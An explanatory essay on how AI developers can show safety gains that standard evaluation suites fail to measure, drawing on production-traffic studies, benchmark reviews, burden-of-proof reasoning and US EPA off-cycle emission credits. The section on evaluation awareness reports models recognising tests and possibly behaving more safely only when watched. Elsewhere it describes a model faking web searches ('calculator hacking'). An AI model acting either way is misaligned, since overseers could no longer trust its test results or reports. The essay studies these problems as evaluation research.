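# Demonstrating AI safety gains that standard evaluation suites do not measure

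## Why standard tests can miss a real safety gain

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each new model for safety before they release it. They run the same set of tests, called a standard evaluation suite, on every model so that they can compare the results. One part of a suite might contain a few hundred requests for help with a crime, scored by the share that the model handles acceptably. A developer who adds a safety measure (new training, a filter, a rule that routes delicate conversations to a different model, a change in the product) will first check whether it improved the suite score. Sometimes the score stays the same or gets worse. The measure may not work, or it may be preventing harm in situations that the suite does not reproduce. A developer who believes the second explanation needs evidence from somewhere else.

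Much of that evidence has to come from production traffic, the conversations and tasks of real users of the released system. A developer can sample these conversations, take one model response (an assistant turn) from each, and measure the share that show a given unwanted behaviour. This share is the behaviour's prevalence, which researchers tend to state per 100,000 turns because most unwanted behaviours are rare. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of responses by hand, so a grader labels them, usually a second language model following written instructions. Standard test suites also use graders, and graders make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's testing of that model, reports that human reviewers agreed with a grader of factual accuracy 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch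 more errors than the humans did.

### Two cases in which test and traffic disagreed

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), reports unsafe responses both in ChatGPT traffic and on OpenAI's tests for four successive releases in the GPT-5 series. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, responses that assisted violent wrongdoing fell 44%, from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic. The unsafe share on OpenAI's test for that category rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between the same two models, so the test alone would have made the new model look worse.

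The opposite happened in the next release. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, disallowed sexual content in production rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns, while the unsafe rate on the test fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. A test that misses a gain can also miss a loss, so pointing out that scores are unreliable does little to help a developer with a disappointing score.

Williams and colleagues drew about 200,000 conversations from each of these three deployments. That implies roughly 70 responses on violent wrongdoing for GPT-5 against 39 for GPT-5.1, and 106 on sexual content for GPT-5.1 against 177 for GPT-5.2. Chance alone would seldom produce gaps of that size. The test results are less certain, because OpenAI warns that its scores vary somewhat, and the researchers had to recompute GPT-5's scores after the graders changed. Still, for violent wrongdoing, the test results moved in the opposite direction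 from the production rate with each successive model. Across GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the production rate was 35.2, 19.7, 24.9 and 15.9 per 100,000, while the unsafe share on the test was 1.8%, 4.1%, 2.1% and 2.9%.

Neither case shows which change to the system was responsible. A new model differs from its predecessor in far more than its safety training. OpenAI also updated system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) while the models were in use, and the users and their requests changed from month to month. When the researchers had old and new models answer the same past conversations, the rate for violent wrongdoing also fell, from 26.1 to 14.3, which suggests that the new model itself accounts for much of the drop in real traffic. The rate for sexual content fell from 56.2 to 37.8 in the same replay, although it rose in real traffic. That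 rise may therefore be due more to what users were asking for, or to something in the live system that was missing from the replay, than to a more permissive model.

### Situations the suite leaves out

An evaluation suite cannot detect a safety gain if the safety measure doesn't apply to any of its prompts. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a web search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and it is the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Because it was new, OpenAI was not yet tracking it, so no score would have changed if an engineer had fixed it while working on something else.

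*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such gaps are common. It reviews 210 safety benchmarks, the published test sets from which developers build much of their suites. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for risks and triggers that the designers defined in advance, 33 look for new variants of familiar risks, and only two found behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks judge isolated, single-turn exchanges and 89% use a fixed set of data. Only 34% state explicitly which risks they cover, so readers of the rest have to guess what an unchanged score rules out.

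Single-turn tests work poorly for many safety measures. OpenAI encourages teenagers to take a break when they use ChatGPT for long stretches, but a test that ends after one reply will never trigger the reminder. It would also miss the effect of a measure that makes a model steadier over an hour-long conversation with a distressed user.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative. They also counted each benchmark once, regardless of how much developers use it, so the percentages don't directly describe the private suites inside AI companies. Some of those suites have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user has a long conversation with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI added these tests partly because some problems emerge only over long exchanges and partly because older tests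 in the same areas had stopped showing differences. On the mental-health version, GPT-5.1 kept to policy in 75.3% of its messages and GPT-5.2 in 97.5%.

There is also some evidence that the gap matters in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. It cites error-prone models whose benchmark scores resembled those of more reliable ones. A developer faces the same problem when an improved model scores the same as the old one. The report also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

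### Prompts that designers chose for their difficulty

Poor coverage cannot fully explain the two GPT-5 cases, since OpenAI's suite included a test, Challenging Prompts, that covered both categories. OpenAI built the test from production conversations in which earlier models had responded badly, and states in the GPT-5.4 card that error rates on it are "not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% of the test's violent-wrongdoing prompts and in about 0.02% of ordinary turns, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1.

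Prevalence in production can fall while the failure rate on a test rises. Prevalence is an average of the model's failure rates on different kinds of conversation, weighted by each kind's share of traffic. A test averages the same failure rates with different weights, which its designers set when they pick the prompts. In an invented example, 1,000 of every 100,000 turns are mildly suspicious requests, on which the old model fails 3% of the time, and 10 are very hard requests, on which it fails 20% of the time. That makes 32 failures (30 plus 2). A safety measure then halves the first failure rate to 1.5% but raises the second to 30%. Failures in production fall to 18 (15 plus 3), while the failure rate on a test made up of very hard requests rises from 20% to 30%. Changes like these would be enough to produce the pattern seen for violent wrongdoing, though Williams and colleagues do not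 establish that this is what happened.

Weights matter between categories as well as within them. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, has similar refusal rates on self-harm (97.8%) and hate speech (95.1%). After weighting, the estimated exposure is about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate speech. (The printed results for violence and sexual content do not follow from the formula and appear to be errors.) The method assumes that a benchmark's prompts are about as hard as the ones users send, which is plainly false for a set like Challenging Prompts.

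Picking prompts by difficulty can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. If a test consists of the old model's failures, the old model will almost by definition do badly on it, and a successor with different weaknesses will look better even if it fails just as often overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a version of this. Two earlier models scored lower than Astra on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. OpenAI calls this expected, since attackers had built the prompts to defeat earlier models.

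Hard prompts are still useful. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, and if it is catastrophic, developers should use hard prompts to provoke it deliberately. But these tests are a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users encounter a problem, so they will show little of the benefit of a safety measure that works mainly in ordinary use.

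A fixed test can give results similar to those from live use when its prompts resemble real traffic, and the developer then has no need to argue that the test missed a gain. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts. On a fixed set of messages resembling production traffic, the main GPT-5 chat model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, which was 64% lower than the 0.145 of its predecessor, GPT-4o. In early trials with live users, OpenAI measured a fall in the prevalence of sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

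### Scores with no room left

Once a model passes nearly every item on a test, the test can show little further improvement. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect on its older test for disallowed content, which no longer gave a useful signal of incremental change. OpenAI moved to the harder set for that reason, but harder tests can become saturated too. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page) because recent models had saturated them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on a related test of whether a model follows system and developer instructions when a user tries to override them, so further improvement in that behaviour can raise the score by at most 0.01 percentage points.

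The GPT-5 data also show a ceiling effect. On extremism, all four models scored 100% on the Challenging Prompts, while the rate in production went from 0.1 per 100,000 turns to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The fall from 2.0 to 0.8 is based on a handful of responses and could be chance. The last rise is based on about 30 responses in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. The test did not detect that rise, and it would also have missed a real fall of the same size.

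Pass/fail scoring also limits the gains a test can show, because it ignores severity. If a safety measure turns detailed instructions for a crime into a vague, useless answer that still breaks the rules, the response counts as a failure both before and after. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of benchmarks use pass/fail outcomes as their main or only measure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Pass/fail scoring can therefore miss a benefit of some current safety training. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safest useful answer to a doubtful request instead of choosing between full help and refusal, and reports that the remaining failures were less severe.

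### Safeguards that sit outside the tested model

A released AI system includes safeguards outside the model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and, after the fact, offline detection and disruption of malicious users. Most of OpenAI's evaluation suite tests only the first layer. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI runs these evaluations "without system-level safeguards" to check whether the model's underlying behaviour is good enough on its own.

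Testing the model alone is sensible, but a suite that does so will return the same score after a developer adds an excellent filter behind the model, because the filter isn't part of the test. OpenAI expected fewer violations from GPT-5.4 in actual use than its model-only estimates implied, because those estimates also left out safeguards outside the model. This is the easiest explanation for a missing gain to verify, since the developer can run the suite again with the filter switched on. OpenAI already does something similar in some cases, testing behaviour towards under-18s with the protections for that group in place.

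The software around a model can also make it less safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models that answer benchmark questions directly with the same models inside scaffolds, which are programs that pass a task to the model in a series of calls and assemble the results. In results pooled over six models, the scaffolded set-ups produced about one additional failure for every 14 cases. So a developer cannot assume that a system is at least as safe as the model inside it, and needs to measure the whole system to support a claim about its safety.

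### Models that can tell a test from real use

The last difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score describes only its behaviour in tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise tests. They ran GPT-5.2 on several well-known test suites covering scheming (covertly pursuing a goal against the developer's wishes), reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task), coding, mathematics and question answering. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each complete transcript and judged whether it came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in every group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real production conversations. The production conversations it labelled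 as evaluations were largely ones in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. Most of the giveaways were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

This shows that a model can spot a test when asked to. It doesn't show that the model under test noticed while it worked, and the figures for that are lower. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the scheming and reward-hacking tests, depending on the group, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. In production it did so in 0.018% of samples. The researchers found no such statements in the coding, mathematics and question-answering tests, even though the detector had recognised nearly all of those as tests.

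This experiment did not include the Challenging Prompts, so it cannot explain the two GPT-5 cases. These prompts come from real conversations and ought to be harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, makes this point about many of the company's own tests.

If a model can recognise a test, the result is weaker evidence, and the error could go in either direction. Let *u* be the rate at which a model would fail on a set of prompts if it took them for ordinary use, and *b* the change in that rate when it recognises the test. The suite measures *u* + *b*, so the difference in score between an old and a new model is the change in *u*, which the developer wants to know, plus the change in *b*, which nobody has measured. Suppose the old model would fail 8% of the time in ordinary use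 and 2% of the time in a test, and the new model 3% and 2%. The suite would show no change, despite a five-point gain in ordinary use. Training could also teach a model to be careful only when a prompt looks like a test, which would improve the score without making users safer. A model might also treat an obvious test as a harmless fiction and comply where it would otherwise have refused, which would make *b* positive.

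A detection rate of 99% is compatible with all of these. In the same study, automated monitors judged that awareness affected the model's decisions more often in the scheming and reward-hacking tests than in replayed production conversations. This suggests that *b* is sometimes nonzero, but not whether it is positive or negative. A developer whose model recognised the test has a reason to distrust a flat score, but still needs separate evidence of a safety gain.

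## Stating a claim that evidence could refute

A developer who believes that the suite missed a gain has to describe the gain precisely enough for some result to prove the claim wrong. "Our new safeguard makes the assistant safer" is too vague for that. If harmful answers fall by 1%, the developer can call it a success. If they rise, the developer can point to another kind of harm, another group of users or another month. Here is the same claim in a form that data could contradict, with an invented product and invented numbers:

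> Version 3 of our output filter, at its default threshold, lowers the share of assistant turns that help a user harass a real person by at least a quarter, from about 60 per 100,000 to 45 or fewer. The claim covers adults who use the consumer app in English. We compare the filter with the same model and system prompt with the filter off, between days 7 and 21 after launch. Version 2 of our harassment grader labels both sets of responses. The share of harmless requests that the assistant refuses rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

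Either a well-measured rate of 55 or a 0.3-point rise in refusals of harmless requests would refute this claim. If there are too few data to distinguish a rate of 45 from one of 55, whether the claim is accepted depends on who has the burden of proof.

### What each part of the claim fixes

Yu and colleagues recommend that evaluators record system prompts, grader versions and scoring rules word for word, along with settings and dates of access, because even a minor change to a prompt may affect safety judgments.

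A claim should cover the same users and products as the data behind it. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded employees, Enterprise customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from OpenAI's coding tool and developer interface, so they describe their rates as most representative of this filtered subset. A developer with similar data would be claiming too much if it reported a gain "for our users".

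A broad label such as "bias" does not define an outcome. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 published benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models differently, and for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were frequently close to zero or negative. A developer who promises "less bias" without naming the measure can therefore look for one that shows an improvement.

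Fixing the measurement period in advance also prevents a developer from choosing it to suit the result. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues specified a window from 7 to 21 days after release. They also found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one deployment than it changed from one deployment to the next. Updates to system prompts may explain some of the variation within a deployment. Because of this variation, a developer who picked the weeks afterwards could find a gain even if the safety measure had done nothing.

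The claim should cover side effects because a system can avoid harmful answers by refusing nearly everything. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless ones. Some metrics reward indiscriminate caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

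### The ladder from activity to harm

Developers measure outcomes at different distances from the harm they want to prevent. Success on one measure does not establish success on the next one closer to the harm.

| Rung | Example | What it fails to show about the next rung |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Accounts banned, messages blocked | Whether the model gives fewer harmful responses |
| Model responses | Harmful responses per 100,000 turns | How many people receive them, and how often |
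| User exposure | People who received a harmful response in a month | Whether anyone acted on it or suffered from it |
| Harm | Injuries, money lost to fraud | (top of the ladder) |

Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for fraud in one month and 2,000 in the next. Its detection may have improved, or fraud may have doubled. It may also have banned more innocent people, and some of the fraudsters will have opened new accounts. The count does not measure how the model answers the fraudulent requests that still reach it.

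A lower rate of harmful responses is better evidence, but exposure also depends on the amount of use. If the rate halves while traffic triples, users receive 50% more harmful responses. Yu and colleagues give an example from their small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the researchers' threshold for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that teenagers have about 46,200 such conversations a month with the OpenAI model and about 2,300 with the Anthropic model. Both estimates rely on an assumed frequency of use and a rough proxy for each product's reach.

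The scale of a score can also mislead. Yu and colleagues point out that a toxicity score can fall from 0.48 to 0.23 without halving users' exposure to harm, and that researchers have seldom checked what such scores correspond to in the world.

Estimating harm takes more assumptions than estimating exposure. In another worked example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply five numbers: GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6%), the share of queries that are relevant attacks (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and typical damages of about $31,600. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. The calculation holds the other four numbers constant, so halving the failure rate would halve the estimate. If attackers responded to a better safeguard by trying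 more often, the saving would be smaller.

The most important question is whether actual harm has fallen, but this is difficult to measure because serious harms are rare, slow to appear and affected by many things besides the AI system. Most developers will have to make their claim about responses or exposure instead, and should label any claim about harm as an inference.

### Three explanations for a flat score

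A flat test score supports no claim by itself, because it fits three explanations:

- The measure produces no gain.
- The gain lies outside the test's coverage. This includes cases where the model recognises the test and behaves differently in ordinary use.
- The test covers the right situations, but the gain is too small for it to detect.

Chance can hide a real gain. On a test with 400 prompts and a 3% failure rate, a safeguard that prevents a quarter of the failures reduces them from 12 to 9, and chance can easily produce a change of three. A test also cannot show improvement in a model that already has a perfect score, though a broader test sometimes can. When Wang and colleagues tried one well-known jailbreak on 22 models, 11 refused every request, but no model had a perfect average over three jailbreaks. They also found no clear link between three agent-safety scores and success at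 ordinary tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. With about 20 models, however, they could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more, and they do not conclude that no link exists.

To tell the three explanations apart, the developer can run the system with and without the safety measure on a fresh random sample of the conversations that the claim covers. The sample needs to be large enough to reveal a gain of the claimed size. The developer also records how often the measure changes a response, both in this sample and in the standard suite.

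If the sample shows no gain, the safety measure does not do what the developer claimed, even if the suite is flawed. If the sample shows a gain and the filter almost never acted on the suite's prompts, the gain is in cases the suite does not cover. If the filter did act on them, the suite probably has too few prompts or too coarse a scale to detect the benefit. The developer should commit to this comparison before seeing the result, because any flat score can be excused by saying that the test doesn't cover the gain.

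### Is the gain only a more capable model?

A reviewer may accept that the new system does better but doubt that the improvement has anything to do with safety work. A more capable model makes fewer factual errors and follows instructions more closely, and some safety tests mostly measure those abilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses its title word for the practice of presenting such improvements as progress on safety, and investigates which benchmarks make this possible.

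The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. After rescaling each benchmark to the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% when the orders match and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

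For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
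| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoidance of social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three sets) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoidance of sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. The correlation could depend as much on the choice of metric as on the subject being measured. For example, two metrics for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%. The higher figure was for the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

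A high correlation does not prove that capability caused the better safety scores, since developers with the resources to build stronger models may also do more safety training. Safety training cannot fully explain the correlation for TruthfulQA, because it was still 69.7% among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages are out of date. Later work supports the general concern but not a fixed list of good and bad benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. Results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. Their finding on bias seems to contradict the low figures from 2024, but part of the difference comes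 from using different versions of the test. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias, and Ren and colleagues had already found a 76.8% correlation with capabilities for one version of BBQ.

Results also vary with the metric and the set of models. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between general knowledge and a score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised, although it had been 0.85 in their first nine models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. A developer therefore cannot answer the objection by citing a general figure for "safety benchmarks".

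A benchmark that has a low correlation with capability may still be a poor measure of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data and found that, apart from the three jailbreak sets, many of the benchmarks that had seemed independent of capability also had little correlation with one another.

Greater capability can mask a safety gain as well as be mistaken for one. Desai and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour. If a developer improves both safety training and capability in the same release, their effects on the score may cancel out.

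### The same model with and without the measure

A developer can answer the capability objection directly by building two systems from one base model that differ only in the safety measure, then testing both on the same conversations. If the measure is a filter, the developer only has to switch it off in one system. For safety training, the developer can train two copies from the same starting point, one with the safety data and one with an equal amount of ordinary data, in case the extra training itself raises capability. Randomised trials can extend the comparison to live users.

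Ren and colleagues call holding the model constant a weak norm, because researchers drop it once a benchmark becomes popular, and they prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design. That is a fair criticism of public leaderboards, but a single developer can write the comparator into its claim, and a reviewer can check whether the developer kept to it. The study's own calibration example also supports holding the model constant, since the Brier score is misleading across models but may isolate calibration when researchers apply different techniques to one model.

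The comparison still needs a separate check on capability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on five sets of ordinary data, using both a standard method and one designed to preserve the model's existing safety training. They then tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts and measured their coherence, as well as their accuracy wherever the training task had checkable answers.

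Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer harmful prompts with a single letter or word. The grader labelled many of these replies unsafe, though they could hardly have helped anyone. The safety score alone would have suggested that the models had become less safe, when they had lost the ability to answer. A grader that counts every unhelpful reply as safe would make the opposite mistake and show a safety gain for a model that can no longer answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that their conclusions could depend on the benchmark and on whether the grader checked for harmful content or for refusals. A developer should therefore report ordinary task performance for both systems and check that the result holds with a second grader.

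### Declaring the assumptions

Even a clean comparison depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications.

Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with tests for catastrophic abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, where the reassuring result is that the model fails. That result means little unless the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, chosen tasks that a dangerous model would have to pass, and drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, and argue that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions in either set. They want regulation to halt development where the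 justification is inadequate.

A claimed safety gain needs a different list of assumptions. For the harassment filter, the developer would have to declare at least that the grader makes similar mistakes with the filter on and off, that people who share their data resemble those who do not, and that blocked users give up. The last assumption fails if a user rephrases a request four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt. The log then contains one harmful turn out of five, instead of the one out of one it would contain without the filter. The rate per turn has fallen by 80%, but the user still has the harmful answer. The developer can check for this by following whole conversations and counting the users who eventually succeed.

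Published assumptions can still be false, and Barnett and Thiergart let experts decide which justifications are adequate. For a claimed gain, though, a weak justification can have a much milder consequence than a halt to development. A developer who cannot show that blocked users give up can still claim fewer harmful responses per turn, but should not claim that fewer people receive them.

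## Who must prove the gain, and two precedents from car testing

Suppose the developer of the harassment filter runs its comparison and finds that harassing answers fall by about a quarter. Chance could explain the difference, but a fair-minded reviewer puts the probability that the gain is real at 80%. The developer wants credit for the gain, which might mean permission to advertise it, to count it towards a requirement or to relax another safeguard.

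The answer depends on two separate rules. The burden of proof decides who must supply the evidence, and so who loses when it is inconclusive. The standard of proof decides how strong the evidence must be. If the developer has the burden, it gets credit under a 75% standard but not under a 90% standard. If critics must instead show with 90% confidence that the filter does nothing, the developer gets credit, because the critics can only reach 20%. Someone who thinks developers should have to prove their claims may still think 90% is too strict.

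### Why the burden belongs with the developer

The developer holds the evidence, including the conversations and the filter's logs, and can turn the filter off. Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured the production rates for the GPT-5 series. If critics had to disprove a claim, they would need to ask the developer for the data, and the developer could win by declining to send it.

The developer also benefits from the claim, and it chooses which gains to claim and when. Making a claim takes little effort, so if every unrefuted claim counted as true, developers could make claims faster than anyone could check them.

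This burden is hard on small developers, who may have too little traffic to prove a gain as real as a large company's. But their critics have even less data, so moving the burden to them would guarantee that nobody finds out whether the gain is real. It would be better to let small developers pool their data, or to offer them a modest form of credit that requires less evidence.

A developer must prove that a safety measure works to get credit for it, but not to use it. It can switch on a filter without proof, provided that the filter does no harm. If the developer later wants to remove an old safeguard because it seems useless, it should have to show that the safeguard is useless, since users bear the risk if the developer is wrong.

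The developer also doesn't have to answer every conceivable doubt, since the list would be endless. Once the developer has shown a sound comparison, a critic who suspects that the grader favours filtered responses should produce some evidence, such as mislabelled responses. Critics can only do this if they can examine labelled responses, so the developer has to provide a sample.

### What an excessive standard costs

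A very high standard of proof affects what developers decide to work on, even if it seems cautious. A safety team might have time for only one of two projects. The first would prevent 10 harmful responses a month and would certainly raise the suite score. The second would prevent 100, but the team expects to end up only 85% sure that it worked. If the standard for gains outside the suite is 95%, the team will get no credit for the second project, so it will choose the first if it needs to show results.

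A uniform standard of proof also works against measures aimed at rare harms. If a harmful response originally occurs 400 times per million turns, a developer needs about 100,000 turns before the measure is introduced and another 100,000 after it to see cases fall from 40 to 20. If the response occurs four times per million, each sample must be about 10 million turns. The measure against the rarer harm will therefore take much longer to prove, even though that harm may be far worse.

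On the other hand, a low standard of proof rewards whoever makes the most claims. It also lets a developer replace a safeguard that works with one that may not. Whether that matters depends on how the developer uses the credit, so a single standard for all uses makes little sense.

### A threshold for each use of the credit

Let *p* be the probability that the gain is real, *B* the benefit of crediting a true gain and *L* the loss from crediting a false one, both compared with giving no credit. On average, giving credit is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when

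*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If *L* is nine times *B*, the reviewer should accept the claim only when the probability exceeds 90%. Here is how the threshold might vary, with invented ratios:

| What the developer may do with the credit | Loss compared with benefit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise the gain | *L* = *B* | 50% |
| Count it towards a safety requirement | *L* = 3*B* | 75% |
| Relax another safeguard | *L* = 9*B* | 90% |

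If the probability that the gain is real were 80%, the developer of the harassment filter could advertise the gain and count it towards a requirement, but could not use the filter as a reason to stop reviewing reported accounts. If the safeguard the developer wanted to relax protected against a catastrophe, *L* might be 99 times *B*, so the threshold would be 99%.

*B* includes the harm that the filter prevents only if the developer would drop the filter without credit. If the developer would keep it running anyway, users are protected either way, and *B* consists of better-informed customers and a stronger incentive for the next safety project. It is easy to overestimate *B* in this case by counting the prevented harm as well.

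Choosing values for *L* and *B* is a policy judgment, and a developer will tend to see *L* as small. The reviewer should therefore set a threshold for each use before any developer submits a claim.

The reviewer cannot determine *p* from a statistically significant result alone. Suppose 100 developers each claim a gain and 10 of them are right. A test that detects 80% of real gains and wrongly passes 5% of false ones would pass 8 true claims and, on average, 4.5 false ones, so a claim that passed would have a 64% chance of being true. If 30 of the 100 developers were right, the figure would be 87%, which is still below the threshold for relaxing a safeguard. The reviewer must therefore also judge how plausible the gain was before the test, which depends largely on whether the developer can explain how the measure works.

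The rule makes two simplifications. It treats a gain as either real or false, but a gain can be real and only half as large as the developer claims. In that case, the reviewer might credit only a cautious estimate of its size. The rule also assumes that the reviewer has to decide now. If two more weeks of data would settle the question with little extra effort, waiting is better than accepting or rejecting the claim immediately.

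### Off-cycle credits in the United States

American regulators had a similar problem with car emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new vehicles and measured them with two standard laboratory tests, one for city driving and one for highways. Some technologies save fuel in ways that these tests do not measure. Reflective paint, for instance, saves fuel by keeping a car cooler in the sun, but the tests take place indoors. The EPA let manufacturers claim "off-cycle" credits for such technologies.

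The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the official collection of US agency rules, sets out the scheme as it stood in July 2014. A technology could earn credit only if the two tests did not adequately capture its benefit and the reduction was "measurable, demonstrable, and verifiable" in the real world, outside the test conditions. The manufacturer also had to show that the technology would keep working for the vehicle's full useful life, or allow for its deterioration. EPA gave no off-cycle credit for crash-avoidance technology or for equipment installed to meet a safety regulation.

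The easiest of the three ways to earn a credit was to use a fixed list. From model year 2014, a manufacturer could look up a technology and claim the stated saving. An efficient licence-plate lamp earned 0.08 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and efficient lamps in every listed position earned 1.0. A system that turns off an idling engine earned a car up to 2.5 grams, but only if EPA had determined that the vehicle mostly ran with the system on. The manufacturer didn't have to measure the saving on its own vehicles, though EPA could ask for supporting data. EPA capped the total from listed values at 10 grams per mile, averaged over all the cars and light trucks the manufacturer sold.

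The second way was to run more laboratory tests. The manufacturer ran five tests at least three times each with the technology off: the two standard tests and three others, which covered hard driving, air conditioning and cold weather. It then repeated the three additional tests with the technology on and averaged those results with the original results for the two standard tests. The credit was the difference between this average and the average with the technology off. It excluded any saving that the standard tests had already measured, so the manufacturer could not count that saving twice.

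If the five tests could not measure the benefit properly, the manufacturer could propose its own method, such as modelling or data from vehicles on the road. It had to explain why the five tests were inadequate and get EPA's approval for the plan in advance. EPA expected the method to cover a wide range of driving conditions and enough vehicles to show the benefit "with strong statistical significance". EPA also published the proposed method for 30 days of public comment. The manufacturer could submit a rebuttal, and EPA then published its decision with reasons. The manufacturer could not earn credits for any model year before the approval.

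An application for either of the two tested routes had to include:

- a description of the technology and how it reduces emissions in conditions that the standard tests do not represent;
- the vehicle models that would carry it;
- the vehicles chosen for testing, with the reasons for choosing them;
- all the required test or simulation data, plus any other data that the manufacturer had considered;
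- for a manufacturer's own method, a complete description of it, with the supporting data;
- the estimated benefit for each model and for the whole fleet;
- evidence of durability.

The size of a credit mattered because the manufacturer could use it to offset other emissions. The manufacturer multiplied the saving per mile by the number of vehicles and by an assumed lifetime mileage, which was 195,264 miles for a car. For 100,000 cars with a credit of 2.5 grams per mile, that comes to about 48,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the technology saved only half as much, the manufacturer could have emitted about 24,400 tonnes that the technology had not offset.

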